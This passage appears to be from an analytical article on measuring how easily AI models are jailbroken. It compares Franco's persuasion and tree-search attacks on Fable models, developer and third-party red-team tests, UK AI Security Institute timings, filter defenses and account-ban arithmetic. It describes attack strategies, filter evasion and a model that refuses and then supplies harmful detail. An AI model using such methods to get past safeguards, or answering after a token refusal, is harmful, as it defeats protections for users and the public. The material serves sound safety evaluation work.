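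The main problem with this comparison is that the attacker changed too. Franco attacked the first two models with prompts from a version of Qwen3-32B that doesn't refuse, and attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with prompts from a newer Qwen model. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised both success rates by a similar factor, whereas persuasion's success rate was 18 times as high on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, and tree search's was less than twice as high. But a better attacker might well matter most for persuasion, because one-shot persuasion allows only one prompt, while tree search lets a mediocre attacker recover from a bad first prompt. Franco also points out that tree search got worse results on child safety with the newer attacker, which is harder to explain by the change of attacker. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer Qwen model would settle the matter, but Franco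 hasn't done that and defends only the direction of the change, not its size.

The five judges disagreed a lot. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the flagged answers, while the other four each confirmed between 58% and 67%. Because Gemini was so strict, a "four out of five" rule usually required all the others to agree. The table shows how the pooled rates depend on the rule.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
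| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap ranks under the most lenient one. The choice of rule changes the figure for Opus 4.8 more than sevenfold, a larger difference than between any two models at the threshold Franco chose.

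Franco read a sample of the answers from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful. Roughly a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker wanted. The old method of searching for refusal phrases would have counted these as failed attacks. However, nobody has checked the judges against human readers on a large sample, and the judges received only the answers that the scoring model had flagged, so they could not catch harmful answers it had missed.

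The study also lacks a baseline, because none of the four attacks sends the request unchanged. A model might simply answer some of the requests, such as those about financial advice. A separate test suggests that the baseline may not be negligible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model replied harmlessly to 94.7% of plainly harmful requests in seven languages, with no jailbreak, no filters and no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation). Anthropic's deliberately strict graders marked the other 5.3% of replies as harmful. The two sets of requests differ, so the 5.3% cannot be subtracted from the study's results.

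The same test, which used no attacker model, gives Franco's ranking some independent support. Fable 5 replied harmlessly 96.9% of the time, somewhat more often than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also scored lower than Opus 5, another recent model. Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit question but then gave related practical detail. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat site, both Fable models scored 99.5%.

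### What the developers' own tests measure

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with its filters on, mainly to see whether it would help with cyberattacks. In one test, an attacker model without refusal training gets 400 calls to the target. It learns which calls the filters blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The attacker has to complete a concrete task in a sealed-off environment, and a program checks whether it did, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Fable 5.1 resisted attack about as well as Fable 5.

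Outside testers also had little success against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, which specializes in attacking AI systems, ran its own trained attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad ends. It obtained useful information on two of the 200, both from the second group. Testers at another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known software exploits. They never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

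OpenAI's main jailbreak tests leave out the filters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that uses a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, which attacker models wrote to jailbreak GPT models. The company reports high refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on what the company calls its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

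A fixed set of this kind makes a new model look more robust than it is. OpenAI itself expects older models to do badly on prompts built to beat them. Suppose two models are each vulnerable to 10% of all possible attack prompts, but to different ones. A collection of prompts that beat the first will make the second look far more robust, although the two are equally easy to jailbreak. A related problem is that a model may have memorized attacks during training. OpenAI partly guards against this by taking half the prompts in the fixed set from an attacker that contributed nothing to Astra's training.

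OpenAI's other test replaces stored prompts with attackers that played no part in the model's training. They converse with the model and change their approach as it replies. OpenAI gives them n attempts, counts the model as successful only if it stays safe in all n, and plots the result for different values of n. The plot is close to the curve that image researchers recommended in 2019. Astra did better than its predecessors. Because these attackers differed considerably from the ones in training, this result is better evidence of real improvement than the refusal rate.

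| Test | Attacker | Filters | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1, tree search (Franco) | program, about 24 prompts | unclear | 8.8% of requests broken |
| Fable 5.1, plain requests (Anthropic) | none | off | 5.3% of replies harmful |
| Fable 5.1, questions (Gray Swan) | trained attacker model | on | 2 of 200 gave useful information |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber jailbreaks (OpenAI) | jailbreak prompts | no figure for the full system | 8.5% not refused |

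Each row measures something different, so the table can't show whether Astra is safer than Fable 5.1. Even the two tests of Fable 5.1 that used an attacker differ in their questions, attacker, number of tries and definition of success.

### Hours of expert work

Government testers often report how long a jailbreak takes to find. The UK AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, general methods that get around a model's safety rules on many requests. According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the time its testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase, but they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

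The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said the Institute took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the difference to developers' investment in protecting a few dangerous areas. A model can therefore look very robust in its system card and still produce something offensive for users within hours of its release.

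Franco's results also vary widely by subject, so an average over the 55 subjects doesn't describe any of them well. The Fable models almost never complied with attempts on cybersecurity, but Fable 5.1 complied with 45.6% of attempts on psychological manipulation, its worst subject. Fable 5's worst subject was misinformation, where it complied with 21.7% of attempts.

These hours are hard to convert into the effort an ordinary attacker would need. When the Institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some defenses so that the testers could attack others separately. An outsider has none of this and would presumably need longer. But a universal jailbreak is much harder to find than a prompt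 that works once, which is enough to count as a success in Franco's study.

### What developers changed

Part of the improvement comes from training on attacks. GCG was too slow for this, but an attacker model writes a new prompt in seconds, so developers can now generate attacks throughout training. OpenAI does this and tests each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

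Models also reason before they answer. OpenAI trains its models to apply written safety policies in that reasoning, and says this makes them harder to jailbreak. This is plausible, since a model that first works out the purpose of a request has more chances to detect a problem than one whose safety training mainly affects its opening words. But OpenAI gives no separate figure for this effect, and persuasion still worked on Fable 5.1, which always reasons before answering, perhaps because a good pretext can mislead the reasoning as well as the answer.

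The third change is the separate filter, or classifier, a second AI system that monitors the conversation and can stop it. An attacker must then get a harmful answer from the model without triggering the filter. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, and set the filter to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe. This catches more attacks but also blocks some legitimate work. OpenAI has added filters that check the model's internal activations as well as its text. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic describe an automated attack that got past deployed filters. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter stops over 99% of attempts at a jailbreak that had led to US export controls.

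Anthropic has also drafted a 0-to-4 scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, because a success rate counts all successes equally. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic says it has found no jailbreak of Fable 5.1 at the top of the scale, which is compatible with a success rate of about 8% on a broad set of requests.

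### What a 5% success rate means

Tree search broke Fable 5 on 5.0% of requests, so an attacker with one typical question has a 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer. Repeating the search probably helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because the large differences between subjects mean that some requests are far more resistant than others.

An attacker who would accept any harmful answer is much more likely to succeed. With 100 different requests, the expected number of successes is five, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

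Franco warns that with millions of interactions a day, a 5% success rate means a steady stream of harmful output. That is right as long as the 5% applies only to attacks. If a service handles ten million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is an attack of this kind, about 50 of the 1,000 attacks would succeed. Applying the 5% to all conversations would give 500,000.

A developer can also close the accounts of people who keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the developer notices each failed attempt with probability d and closes the account at once. The chance that an account gets a harmful answer before it is closed is

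p / (p + (1 − p) · d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the developer bans an account when it notices a failed attempt, the chance of succeeding before a ban is 5% if the developer notices every failure, 9.5% if it notices half, and 34% if it notices one in ten. An attacker who can open new accounts would need an average of 20, about 11 or about 3 accounts, respectively.

Developers can't realistically close an account after one blocked request, because filters also block innocent users. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, which lowers p for them without shutting anyone out. Suppose a developer allows each account ten refusals. A tree search can use all ten on a single request before it finishes. One-shot persuasion uses only one refusal per request. At the 7.6% success rate Franco measured on Fable 5.1, an attacker allowed ten refusals has a 55%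 chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The two attacks had nearly the same success rate on that model, but blocking accounts after repeated refusals hinders tree search much more.
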